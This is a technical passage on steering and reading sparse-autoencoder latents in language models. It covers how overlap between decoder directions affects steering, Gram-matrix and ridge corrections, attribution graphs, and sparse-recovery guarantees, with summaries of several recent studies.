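If a latent's neighbours have related meanings, a push that spreads to them may strengthen the intended effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether the decoder alone can predict how strongly to steer each latent. They chose latents that fire more on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. For each one, they found the smallest steering coefficient on a fixed grid that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points over 100 prompts, and compared it with the latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours.

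The table gives the rank correlation between how crowded a latent is and the coefficient it needed, counting only latents that reached the target. A negative value means that more crowded latents tended to need smaller coefficients.

| Model and layer | Latents in the SAE | Latents that reached the target | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 88 | −0.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | 89 | −0.44 |
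| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | 73 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 73 | −0.55 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | 54 | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | 300 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | 300 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 32,768 | 98 | about 0 |

The pattern holds in most of these cases, but it isn't precise enough to choose a coefficient. A regression on the geometric measures and on how often latents fire together explained at most 7% of the variance in the required coefficients, partly because the grid was coarse. In the first row of the table, almost every latent needed a coefficient of 2, 3 or 5. The pattern also disappeared in layer 24 of the 2B model, where steering often made the text incoherent. In Qwen3-8B, the latents that never reached the target tended to be the crowded ones, the opposite of what one would expect.

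Khan and colleagues think that steering a crowded latent works well because it also recruits its neighbours. As evidence, they report that the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as aligned with a "refusal direction" as the neighbours of the other latents. But they defined this direction as the average of the selected latents' decoder directions, so a latent surrounded by other selected latents will have aligned neighbours almost automatically. A better test would use a refusal direction that doesn't depend on the SAE.

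The experiment also can't show that crowded latents are better for steering. Their overlap with neighbouring latents spreads the steering effect, which helps if the neighbours all promote refusal but causes side effects if some represent something else. Khan and colleagues left side effects to future work.

### Steering with several latents at once

Overlap also changes the length of a steering vector that researchers build by adding several decoder directions. The squared length of the sum equals the sum of all entries in the directions' Gram matrix. Three perpendicular unit vectors therefore have a sum of length √3, or about 1.73.

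Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Qwen3-1.7B with three latents, which they had labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer, and wonder. The cosines between their directions are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the sum has length

√(3 + 2 × (−0.018 + 0.236 + 0.110)) ≈ 1.91

With a coefficient of −500 on each direction, the total push has a length of about 956, instead of the 866 that perpendicular directions would give. The philosophy reading falls by 609, the self-disclaimer reading by 546 and the wonder reading by 673, because each direction also receives part of the push along the other two. In Gemma 2 2B, where the three directions were almost exactly perpendicular, their sum had a length of 1.72.

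Comparisons between steering one latent and steering several can be confounded by the length of the steering vector. At a coefficient of +500, steering all three latents put philosophical vocabulary into 88.9% of responses to unrelated requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, while steering the philosophy latent alone put it into none. But the combined steering vector was almost twice as long. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen doubled the coefficient of the single latent, the vocabulary appeared in 55.6% of responses, so most of the original difference came from the vector's length. The text in both conditions was also very repetitive, so these percentages measure whether the vocabulary appeared, not whether the answers were sensible.

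The effect of a push depends on which directions it combines as well as on its length. With all three latents at a coefficient of −500, 7 of 72 responses were recipes that kept their headings and layout but had meaningless codes in place of the content. The same happened in 1 of 90 responses with the philosophy latent alone at −1000 and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions at −1000. All of these pushes changed the activations by a similar amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried five other sets of three latents, with similarly low cosines and the same total length. None of their 360 responses had this pattern, although these sets broke the text in other ways more often. The comparison with the single latent is less certain, because 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 are small counts with overlapping confidence intervals.

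Researchers who want to control two properties of a text at once need to know how far the two pushes overlap. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, measured this in diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill in all positions over many steps. They steered sentiment, topic and style with 20 latents each, and computed the cosine between the total pushes for each pair of properties. Across 42 combinations of model, layer and pair, the results were:

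| | Average absolute cosine | Largest absolute cosine |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 latents for each property | 0.121 | 0.734 |
| Without latents that both properties share | 0.057 | 0.145 |

The largest value was for sentiment and formality, which shared three latents. Sharing latents therefore causes much more of the coupling than overlap between different latents does, and it is much easier to fix.

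Zhou and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the cosine from the Gram matrix. Let G_AB contain the inner products between the two sets of directions, and let G_AA and G_BB contain those within each set. If the sets share no latents, then

|cosine| ≤ σ_max(G_AB) / √(σ_min(G_AA) σ_min(G_BB))

where σ_max and σ_min are a matrix's largest and smallest singular values, the most and the least by which it can stretch a vector. This limit holds for any mixture of the latents, so someone could check it before steering. In practice it was 1 or more in 36 of the 42 cases, which says nothing, since no cosine exceeds 1. Shared latents aren't the only reason, because 20 pairs had none and the limit was useful for only six of them. Near-duplicates within a set are enough to ruin it. Two directions with a cosine of 0.98 have a σ_min of 0.02, because they can almost cancel and leave a short vector that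 points somewhere quite different.

A small cosine between two pushes doesn't guarantee separate effects either. In one of the models, steering changed properties it wasn't meant to affect by up to 57 percentage points when the push was the same at every step, and by up to 33 points when it was concentrated on the steps where the target property was forming. Both methods used the same decoder directions, so the difference must come from the timing and amount of the push. Some properties, such as positive sentiment and formality, also occur together in ordinary text, and no choice of directions will fully separate them.

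Feature splitting is a reason to include a latent's neighbours when steering. Researchers often choose the latents whose firing differs most between two contrasting sets of texts. If the SAE has split a feature, this selection may miss some of its latents even though their directions would work just as well. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that replacing half of the top 100 latents with random lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering. Their method keeps the number of latents fixed but fills some of the places with close neighbours of the top latents, each weighted by its cosine similarity.

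This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons (two models, three tasks and four ways of scoring latents), with little change in fluency. The gains were mostly small, ranging from 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points and averaging 1.4. Adding similar directions produces a longer vector, as in the Qwen example, so part of the gain may come from the added length unless one lowers the steering strength to match.

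### SAE steering against simple baselines

Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and found that SAEs did worse than several simple alternatives. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this was largely due to the choice of latents and their labels. AxBench used automatically written labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead took labels from the topic tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They matched latents to tags by how well a latent's firing predicted the tag, dropped latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site.

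They then steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero. At several sites, the selected latents scored about as well as AxBench reported for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights, but prompting the model to include the concept worked better.

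Jørgensen and Hansen got this result after tuning the strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench used one strength for all of them. They also started from latents that matched some topic well, while most people who want to steer a model start from a concept, and the SAE may not have a latent for it. And they took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the new topics. Prompting did better with the new labels than with the old ones, probably because the new labels were simpler, so LoRA might have done better too.

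Still, the choice of latents clearly matters. A random sample of 100 latents with Neuronpedia labels scored about as poorly as in AxBench, and the selected latents beat random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels. So the AxBench result doesn't show that decoder directions in general work poorly for steering.

Good steering does not prove that a direction is a true feature. The SAEs in this experiment had an L0 of about 10, but features stop mixing only at around 200, according to the proxy in *Sparse but Wrong*. These SAEs still steered about as well as SAEs with a higher L0. Topic steering is a weak test for mixing because a "baseball" direction that also contains some "sport" will still produce text about baseball.

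A label based on when a latent fires can also fail to predict what steering with it does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's self-disclaimer latent fires on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", which appeared in 87.5% of the model's responses to questions about its identity. Adding the latent's direction should have made them at least as common, but at a coefficient of +500 the rate fell to 34.4%, and the model talked about contemplation and introspection instead. Most of these responses were repetitive, so the coefficient may have been too large. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen got cleaner evidence by subtracting the direction of a latent in Gemma 2 2B. Disclaimers became less common, as expected, but the share of responses in which the model spoke as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the text remained about as varied as usual.

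### Circuits and the set of active latents

A circuit is a chain of steps inside a network that leads to some output. To trace one, researchers can train SAEs on several layers and draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the latents that fire on a particular input and whose edges estimate how much each one contributes to later ones. A simple estimate of the edge from latent i to latent j in a later layer is

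zᵢ (wⱼ·Jdᵢ)

Here wⱼ is the later latent's encoder direction, and J is the derivative of the later activation with respect to the earlier one. The decoder direction dᵢ contains everything the latent writes, including parts that belong to other features. If a "labrador" latent has absorbed the "dog" direction, the graph can show an edge from "labrador" to a later latent that responds only to dogs in general, and no edge from "dog", because the "dog" latent didn't fire.

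The formula also holds the set of active latents fixed. This is fine for describing the original input, but people usually want to use a graph to predict what happens if they remove or change a latent. Suppose the later SAE zeroes every reading below 1, and latent A has a reading of 1.4, of which an earlier latent contributes 0.6. The graph predicts that removing the earlier latent will lower A's coefficient to 0.8, but 0.8 is below the threshold, so the coefficient falls to zero. Suppose also that latent B had a reading of 0.9, with −0.5 coming from the same earlier latent. Removing that latent raises B's reading to 1.4 and switches it on. The graph can't predict this, because B was off on the original input and so has no node.

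A TopK SAE makes such changes even more common, because whenever one latent drops out of the top k, another becomes active, even if its own pre-activation hasn't changed.

When the set of active latents changes, the best coefficients for the remaining latents change too. Suppose two unit-length decoder directions, d₁ and d₂, have a cosine of 0.5 and the activation is d₁ + d₂, so both coefficients are 1. An intervention weakens the second component to 0.6, and the second latent switches off. The best coefficient for the first latent is now d₁·(d₁ + 0.6d₂) = 1.3. This coefficient has risen by 30% even though the intervention didn't change the strength of the first feature.

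Using a graph to predict the effects of interventions therefore requires selecting its latents again after each intervention and recomputing their coefficients. This adds latents that the original graph lacked and removes those that no longer fire. But it also means that the effects of combined interventions can't be found by adding up edges in a single graph, because two interventions together may switch latents on or off that neither would switch alone.

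Coefficients that fit the activation more closely don't always predict the model's behaviour better. Researchers can check this with a patching test, in which they replace the activation with its reconstruction and see whether the output stays the same. Suppose the activation is (1, 0), the output equals the first entry, and the one active latent has the direction (0.8, 0.6). The coefficient with the lowest squared error is 0.8. It reconstructs (0.64, 0.48), so the output falls from 1 to 0.64. A coefficient of 1.25 reconstructs (1, 0.75), which has a higher squared error (0.56 against 0.36) but keeps the output at 1. This happens because squared error counts both entries equally, although only the first affects the output. Recomputing coefficients to reduce squared error can therefore make a graph's predictions worse, and only a test on the model's output would reveal it.

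## Correcting for overlap with the Gram matrix

If the active latents are known and their decoder directions are linearly independent, solving a small linear system removes the interference from their plain inner products with the activation. The solution is exact when the active latents fully explain the activation. However, it is more sensitive to noise than the plain inner products, and it doesn't determine which direction to add when steering.

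### Solving for the coefficients

Let S be the set of active latents, D_S the matrix of their decoder directions, and z_S their coefficients. If x = D_S z_S, multiplying both sides by D_Sᵀ gives the plain inner products:

D_Sᵀx = D_SᵀD_S z_S = G_S z_S

Here G_S contains only the rows and columns of the Gram matrix that belong to S. It has an inverse because the directions are linearly independent, so

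z_S = G_S⁻¹D_Sᵀx

For example, let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine of 0.6, and let x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8). The plain inner products are 2.6 and 2.2. The first is too high by 0.6 × 1 and the second by 0.6 × 2. Solving the two equations gives

z₁ = (2.6 − 0.6 × 2.2) / (1 − 0.6²) = 2

z₂ = (2.2 − 0.6 × 2.6) / (1 − 0.6²) = 1

Subtracting 0.6 times the other latent's reading removes too much, because that reading also contains interference. For the first latent, the subtraction leaves 1.28, and dividing by 0.64 gives the correct value of 2.

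If part of x lies outside the span of the active directions, the same formula gives the coefficients with the lowest squared error. At that minimum, the unexplained part is perpendicular to every active direction, so D_Sᵀ(x − D_S z_S) = 0, which rearranges to the equation above.

With 40 active latents, the correction means solving 40 equations for each token, which takes little compute. But the result depends on which latents are in S. If S contains only the first latent, the formula gives 2.6 instead of 2. S also can't be the whole dictionary, because G has no inverse when there are more latents than dimensions. The correction therefore requires choosing S first, and the next section covers that choice.

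### Dual vectors

Each corrected coefficient is also a single inner product, zᵢ = d̃ᵢ·x, where the dual vector d̃ᵢ is a column of D_S G_S⁻¹. In the example, the dual vectors are

d̃₁ = (1, −0.75) and d̃₂ = (0, 1.25)

The first dual vector has inner product 1 with d₁ and 0 with d₂, and the second has inner product 0 with d₁ and 1 with d₂. Geometrically, the dual vector for dᵢ is the part of dᵢ orthogonal to all the other active directions, lengthened until its inner product with dᵢ is 1. For two directions with cosine ρ, each dual vector has length 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 here.

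In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.3, the untied encoder direction that corrected the readings was a dual vector, so it worked for only one set of active latents.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for a model in which each feature is either present or absent and the activation contains random noise. If a feature's direction overlaps with another's but isn't parallel to it, no single inner product followed by a fixed function can give the exact probability, for every input, that the feature is present. The result applies to ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs but not to TopK SAEs, where whether a latent fires depends on all the other readings.

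### Reading a feature and writing one

The dual vector is the right direction for reading a coefficient, but it isn't automatically the right direction to add. In the example, the two possible pushes have these effects:

| Vector added to x | Change in the plain inner products with d₁ and d₂ | Change in the corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| d₁ | +1 and +0.6 | +1 and 0 |
| d̃₁ | +1 and 0 | +1.56 and −0.94 |

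Adding a decoder direction changes only its own corrected coefficient, while adding a dual vector changes only the plain inner product with the matching decoder direction. For example, adding the dual vector for d₁ increases the coefficient on d₁ too much and adds a negative amount of d₂ to cancel the effect on the inner product with d₂.

Whether adding d₁ or adding d̃₁ is selective depends on how later layers read the activation. Suppose a neuron in a later layer responds to feature 2. If its weights point along d₂, adding d₁ raises its input by 0.6, while adding d̃₁ leaves it unchanged. If its weights point along d̃₂, adding d₁ leaves its input unchanged, while adding d̃₁ lowers it by 0.94.

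The decoder doesn't show whether a language model's later layers read features without crosstalk. If two features often occur together, training pushes the later layers to read them this way, just as the untied encoders of Costa and Tolooshams learned to do for latents that often fire together. Adding one feature's decoder direction would then affect only how the later layers read that feature. If the two features rarely occur together, training applies little of this pressure, and adding the same direction may also affect how the later layers read the other feature.

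Removing a latent raises the same problem. Some interventions remove everything along d₁ by subtracting (d₁·x)d₁. In the example this leaves (0, 0.8), which equals d₂ − 0.6d₁. The plain inner product with d₂ drops from 2.2 to 0.64, although feature 2 alone would give 1. Subtracting the corrected contribution, 2d₁, leaves exactly d₂, but d₂ has an inner product of 0.6 with d₁, so a later neuron that reads along d₁ could respond as if some of feature 1 remained. The first method is better for removing everything along d₁, and the second for leaving feature 2 intact.

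The corrected contribution is the oblique projection of x onto the line through d₁, taken parallel to d₂ instead of at right angles to d₁. Oblique projection also works for subspaces, so it could separate features that have several directions each. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) uses oblique projections to divide a network's predictions among its input variables when the parts of the network's representation that depend on those variables overlap. The paper doesn't apply the method to SAEs.

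Another approach is to choose the push by its effect on the model's output. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, starts from the gradient q of some target quantity, such as the model's preference for a true answer over a false one. The gradient shows how the target reads the activation, and researchers often add q itself. Let M be the matrix for which ½δᵀMδ approximates how much a small push δ changes the model's predicted probabilities. The push that reaches a given change in the target with the least total disturbance is then proportional to

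(M + αI)⁻¹q

where α is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable, and the disturbance includes a small penalty on the length of the push. Like the Gram-matrix correction, this formula uses an inverse matrix to turn a reading direction into a writing direction.

Picozzi compared the two pushes on 216 prompts, in 18 combinations of model and target, taking many small steps along each path. For the same change in the target, the plain gradient caused 11 to 127 times as much accumulated change in the predictions as the other push. The other push was bound to have some advantage, because the comparison measures nearly the same quantity that its method minimises. A harder test used pushes computed from four prompts and applied to eight others. These pushes moved the target in the right direction on average in all 24 settings, and the plain gradient changed the predictions on a set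 of reference texts about three to six times as much. The matrix M had been computed from those same reference texts, so the test doesn't show how well the advantage holds on other text. None of these pushes came from SAE latents, but the results suggest that using a reading direction as a writing direction can change the predictions much more than necessary.

### A correction fitted to measured effects

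Chalnev, Siu and Conmy measured the effects of steering in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024), which avoided assumptions about how later layers use the activation. They added a vector to layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, generated text with the steered model, and ran that text through the unsteered model and a Gemma Scope SAE. They defined the vector's effect as the average change in each of the SAE's 16,384 coefficients, compared with text generated without steering.

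Adding a latent's decoder direction can have effects very different from what the latent's label suggests. One latent fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder direction made the model write the digits of years, so the largest effects were on other latents. The Gram matrix couldn't have predicted this, because the effect depends on what usually comes after a date in text.

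Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear map to them:

effect ≈ Bs + b

Here s is the steering vector, B has one row per latent, and b is the part of the effect that doesn't depend on s. To target latent j, SAE-targeted steering scales row j of B and the vector Bᵀb to length 1, then subtracts the second from the first. This favours vectors with a large effect on latent j and removes some of the effect that all steering vectors share.

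They tested the method on nine topics, such as London and weddings, with 256 short texts per setting. A language model scored each text for the topic and for coherence, and the overall score is the product of the two. The table shows each method's score at its best steering strength, averaged across topics.

| Steering vector | Average score | Topics on which it beat the decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
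| Difference between average activations | 0.12 | 4 of 9 |
| Decoder direction | 0.13 | – |
| SAE-targeted steering | 0.37 | 8 of 9 |
| Pseudoinverse of B | 0.11 | 5 of 9 |
| Rotated decoder direction | 0.31 | 9 of 9 |

SAE-targeted steering was clearly better than both standard methods on seven topics. On London, it scored 0.58, while the other two scored below 0.01. It also did best on eight of the nine topics in Gemma 2 9B.

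The pseudoinverse in the fourth row is the method most similar to the Gram-matrix correction. It gives the vector whose predicted effect is as close as possible to a change in latent j alone, computed by multiplying row j of B by (BᵀB)⁻¹. In theory this should be the most selective choice, but it did slightly worse on average than the uncorrected decoder direction, probably because the inverse amplifies directions in which the measured effects are small, where the fitted map is mostly noise.

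Chalnev and colleagues suggest that row j already partly accounts for side effects. They scaled each vector in the fitting data so that it raised the model's loss by the same amount. A vector that affected many latents strongly therefore had to be shorter, which made its measured effect on latent j smaller.

The last row of the table makes it doubtful that removing overlap explains the improvement. The method in that row rotates all the decoder directions together to align them with the measured effects, then subtracts the same shared vector. A rotation leaves every cosine between the directions unchanged, so it can't reduce their overlap, yet the method achieved most of the gain. Part of the gain may come from the shared vector. Subtracting it without steering towards any topic raised the coherence score from 0.64 to 0.72, although Chalnev and colleagues warn that the judge may have preferred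 text with more proper nouns.

### Noise and nearly parallel directions

The poor result for the pseudoinverse points to a weakness of any correction that inverts a matrix. Suppose the activation contains random noise with variance σ² along every direction. A plain inner product with a unit vector then also has a noise variance of σ². A corrected coefficient is an inner product with a dual vector, which is longer, so its variance is σ² times the dual vector's squared length. For two active latents with cosine ρ, that is σ²/(1 − ρ²):

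| Cosine | Variance of a corrected coefficient | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10σ² | 1.05σ |
| 0.6 | 1.56σ² | 1.25σ |
| 0.9 | 5.26σ² | 2.29σ |
| 0.98 | 25.3σ² | 5.03σ |

The plain inner product has less noise but contains the interference ρz₂. Comparing the expected squared errors shows that the correction improves the first latent's reading only if

|z₂| > σ/√(1 − ρ²)

The right-hand side is the standard deviation in the last column, so the correction helps only when the neighbour's coefficient is larger than the noise in a corrected coefficient. The neighbour's coefficient has to exceed 1.25σ at a cosine of 0.6 and 5σ at a cosine of 0.98.

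The errors in the two corrected coefficients are also correlated. At a cosine of 0.98, their sum has a variance of only 1.01σ², while their difference has a variance of 100σ². The activation therefore determines the pair's total strength well but contains little information about how that total divides between the two latents. If the latents are pieces of one split feature, the total may be enough, and merging them is more sensible than separating them.

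This problem can occur even when no pair of directions has a high cosine. Suppose three active directions all have cosines of −0.49 with each other. They lie almost in a plane, about 120° apart, so equal amounts of all three nearly cancel, and the variance of each corrected coefficient is about 17σ². The smallest eigenvalue of G_S is a better test than the pairwise cosines, because some combination of the coefficients has a noise variance of σ² divided by that eigenvalue. Here the eigenvalue is 0.02, the same as for two directions with a cosine of 0.98.

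### Ridge regularisation

The usual way to limit the noise is to add a positive number α to each diagonal entry of G_S before inverting it:

z_S = (G_S + αI)⁻¹D_Sᵀx

This is called ridge regularisation, and it minimises ‖x − D_S z_S‖² + α‖z_S‖². It shrinks the coefficients towards zero. A combination of coefficients along an eigenvector of G_S with eigenvalue λ keeps a fraction λ/(λ + α) of its true size, so ridge has the largest effect on combinations with small λ, which are also the most affected by noise.

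In the example with a cosine of 0.6, α = 0.1 changes the coefficients from 2 and 1 to 1.81 and 1.01. At a cosine of 0.98, the bias is much larger. If only the first latent is active, with strength 1, the sum of the two coefficients shrinks to 95% of its true value and their difference to 17%. The estimated coefficients are then 0.56 and 0.39, so the second latent appears to be active when it isn't. But the same α reduces the noise variance of each coefficient from 25.3σ² to 0.92σ².

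Whether this is worthwhile depends on the noise. The table gives the expected squared error, added up over both coefficients, for this example:

| Method | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inner products | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Exact correction | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Ridge with α = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The exact correction is best when there is little noise, and ridge is better when there is more. If the coefficients varied independently around zero with variance τ², the best choice would be α = σ²/τ². SAE coefficients are never negative, so this formula is only a rough guide. In practice, one would choose α by testing how well the results predict something else.

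As α grows, the corrected coefficients become proportional to the plain inner products, so ridge lies between full correction and no correction. Picozzi proves a similar result for steering, where the corrected push approaches the plain gradient as α grows and loses its advantage.

### Other inner products

An analyst can replace the ordinary inner product with one defined by a matrix M, as the earlier section on comparing features explained. The Gram matrix then becomes G_M = D_SᵀMD_S and the readings become D_SᵀMx. The corrected coefficients are

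z_S = G_M⁻¹D_SᵀMx

If the active latents explain the whole activation, so that x = D_S z_S exactly, the readings equal G_M z_S, and the formula returns the true coefficients for any M that makes G_M invertible. Changing the inner product changes the cosines and the plain readings, but the correction undoes both changes. In that case, a researcher who corrects the readings doesn't need to know the right inner product.

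If the directions in D_S leave a remainder e, the formula adds G_M⁻¹D_SᵀMe to the coefficients. This term depends on M, so the choice of inner product determines which parts of the remainder the coefficients compensate for. In the patching example from the previous section, with activation (1, 0) and direction (0.8, 0.6), the ordinary inner product gave a coefficient of 0.8. With an M that counts only the first entry, the Gram matrix is 0.64 and the reading is 0.8, so the coefficient is 0.8/0.64 = 1.25, the value that preserved the output.

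One principled choice for M is the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix, which gives less weight to noisier entries. The corrected coefficients then have the lowest variance of any linear method that is exact without noise. Vafaii and colleagues use a Gram matrix of this kind, and their method estimates a separate noise level for each entry of the activation during training. Weighting by the inverse covariance is best for random noise, but not necessarily for features that the SAE has missed, and not for someone who cares mainly about the model's output. A causal inner product, or one based on effects on the output, would weight the remainder differently.

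### The Gram matrix of the codes

Some recent training methods use a different matrix that also has one row and one column per latent:

C = E[zzᵀ]

Each entry of C is the average of zᵢzⱼ over inputs, so it describes how strongly two latents fire together. C is sometimes called the code Gram matrix, so it is easy to confuse with G = DᵀD, which describes how the decoder directions overlap. Two perpendicular directions whose latents always fire together give a diagonal G but a non-diagonal C, and two overlapping directions whose latents never fire together give the reverse. The effective interference of Costa and Tolooshams is the product of the matching entries in G and C.

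The two matrices solve opposite problems. The inverse of G_S gives the best coefficients for known directions, while the inverse of C gives the best directions for known coefficients:

D = E[xzᵀ]C⁻¹

Dorrell derives a ridge version of this formula for an SAE whose loss also penalises the length of the decoder columns.

Suppose feature 1 is present on every input, feature 2 is present on half of them, both have strength 1 when present, and their directions v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular. With the correct codes, the average of xz₁ is v₁ + ½v₂, because feature 2 is present half the time latent 1 fires. The average of xz₂ is ½v₁ + ½v₂. Multiplying by C⁻¹ recovers v₁ exactly, as twice the first average minus twice the second, and a similar combination gives v₂. In this case G is the identity matrix, so correcting with G would change nothing.

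C also affects how fast an SAE learns. For fixed codes, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the decoder is proportional to (D − D*)C, where D* is the best decoder for those codes. If a latent fires a thousand times less often than another, its diagonal entry in C is about a thousand times smaller, and its direction improves that much more slowly. Multiplying the gradient by C⁻¹ removes the difference. Vafaii and colleagues prove that without this step, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i, the slowest part of a decoder with p latents takes at least p times as long to learn as the fastest. For 16,384 latents, Adam, the optimiser most SAEs use, reduces this minimum factor from 16,384 to about 128 under simplified conditions.

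Picozzi tested this on TopK SAEs by multiplying each decoder update by the inverse of C, with a small α added to its diagonal. He planted artificial features with known directions in real activations from Pythia-410M, at half the typical strength of the background. The correction raised the average absolute cosine between the planted directions and their matched decoder directions from 0.167 to 0.480, with improvement in all three random seeds. The best match among several thousand random directions in that space would have a cosine of about 0.12, so ordinary training had barely found the planted features. A cosine of 0.480 still corresponds to an angle of 61°, so the corrected decoder directions remained far from the planted ones.

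Vafaii and colleagues' method, BeFOND, combines a similar update with a new way of computing the codes. It adjusts each input's code in repeated steps instead of using an encoder. In these steps, active latents with overlapping directions suppress one another through the off-diagonal entries of a Gram matrix, so BeFOND uses both kinds of matrix. In synthetic data with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, it recovered directions and detected rare features better than the SAEs they compared it with.

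They then trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 524,288 latents, it scored 0.827 on a test of whether one attribute of a concept can be changed without affecting others, against 0.748 for a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same amount of data. A classifier using a single BeFOND latent was right 78.9% of the time, against 77.4% for one using a latent from the best SAE with an ordinary encoder trained on that amount of data. The differences were smaller with five latents. BeFOND takes more computation per token.

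These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from C, because BeFOND changes the codes and the decoder updates together. A method that also computes codes in repeated steps but trains its decoder with Adam scored only 0.685 on the attribute test. This suggests that the decoder updates matter, although the two methods differ in other ways. Picozzi's experiment isolates the decoder update better because it keeps the ordinary encoder, but it measures recovery only for artificial features.

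## Correction when there are more directions than dimensions

The full Gram matrix of an SAE has no inverse, so an analyst has to find the active latents before correcting their coefficients, and finding them is the harder task. An SAE's encoder finds them in one pass. Older signal-processing algorithms take many steps per input but can be more accurate if the directions are right.

### Three directions in a plane

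Adding a third direction, d₃ = (0, 1), to the two from the previous section, d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), gives a Gram matrix G with rows (1, 0.6, 0), (0.6, 1, 0.8) and (0, 0.8, 1). Its determinant is zero because 0.6d₁ − d₂ + 0.8d₃ = 0. Adding any multiple of (0.6, −1, 0.8) to a code therefore changes neither the reconstruction nor the plain inner products, so Gz = Dᵀx has infinitely many solutions.

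For x = 2d₁, three of these solutions are:

| Code | Active latents | Sum of absolute coefficients | Sum of squared coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (1.64, 0.60, −0.48) | 3 | 2.72 | 3.28 |
| (0, 3.33, −2.67) | 2 | 6 | 18.2 |

When there is no inverse, the standard substitute is the pseudoinverse, which returns the solution with the smallest sum of squares. This solution, shown in the second row, reconstructs x exactly, but it has three active features instead of one, and one of the three is negative.

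The problem is much worse in a large dictionary. The Gemma example has 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions. If an activation consists of one decoder direction at strength 1, the pseudoinverse gives that latent a coefficient of 2,304/16,384 on average, or 0.14, and spreads the rest over the other latents. Ridge regularisation makes the full matrix invertible but doesn't solve this, because for small α it gives nearly the same code as the pseudoinverse.

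Both methods penalise squared coefficients, which favours many small ones over a few large ones. Minimising the sum of absolute coefficients gives the correct code here. Allowing only non-negative coefficients also does, but that constraint isn't enough in general. For x = 2d₂, the code (1.2, 0, 1.6) is also non-negative and reconstructs x exactly.

### When the sparsest code is the right one

Suppose the true code has k active latents and the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder directions is μ. A standard result on sparse recovery guarantees that this code is the only one with k or fewer active latents that reconstructs x exactly if

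k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

This is the independence test from the section on identification, (2k − 1)μ < 1, rearranged. The same condition guarantees that practical algorithms find the code. If the activation is scaled so that the largest coefficient is 1, the other k − 1 active latents can each change the reading of the latent with that coefficient by at most μ, so its reading is at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. The reading of an inactive latent is at most kμ. If 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, the latent with the highest reading must be active, and this inequality rearranges to (2k − 1)μ < 1.

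For μ = 0.02, the limit is 25.5, so the guarantee covers up to 25 active features. With 25 active features, the strongest has a reading of at least 0.52 and an absent feature has a reading of at most 0.50. With 26, the lower bound for the strongest feature falls to 0.50 and the upper bound for an absent one rises to 0.52, so the guarantee no longer holds. For μ = 0.6, the limit is 1.33, so the guarantee covers only one active feature.

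The three directions in the plane have μ = 0.8, which also gives a limit of one. Here, two active features really are ambiguous. The activation from the previous section, 2d₁ + d₂, also equals 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₃. Both codes have two active latents, so we can't use sparsity to choose between them.

In a large dictionary, the guarantee is usually far too pessimistic. It depends on the largest of 134 million cosines, and it assumes that every active latent overlaps with every other latent by that much, always in the most harmful direction. Suppose a dictionary has 100 pairs of near-duplicates, and 40 of its 16,384 latents are active at random. Both members of at least one pair are active on only about 0.06% of inputs. On nearly 40% of inputs, at least one latent from these pairs is active, and an algorithm might pick its near-duplicate by mistake. But the chosen direction would be almost right, and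 the other latents would hardly be affected. Yet these 100 pairs reduce the guarantee to one active feature for the whole dictionary.

Results for random directions are closer to the typical case. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of recovering 100 active features out of a million. Algorithms that search for the active set need about 920 dimensions, while a fixed linear map needs about 20,000. They point out that a typical language model has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two. Both figures leave out constant factors, so they show how differently the two requirements grow but can't establish exactly which methods would work for a given model.

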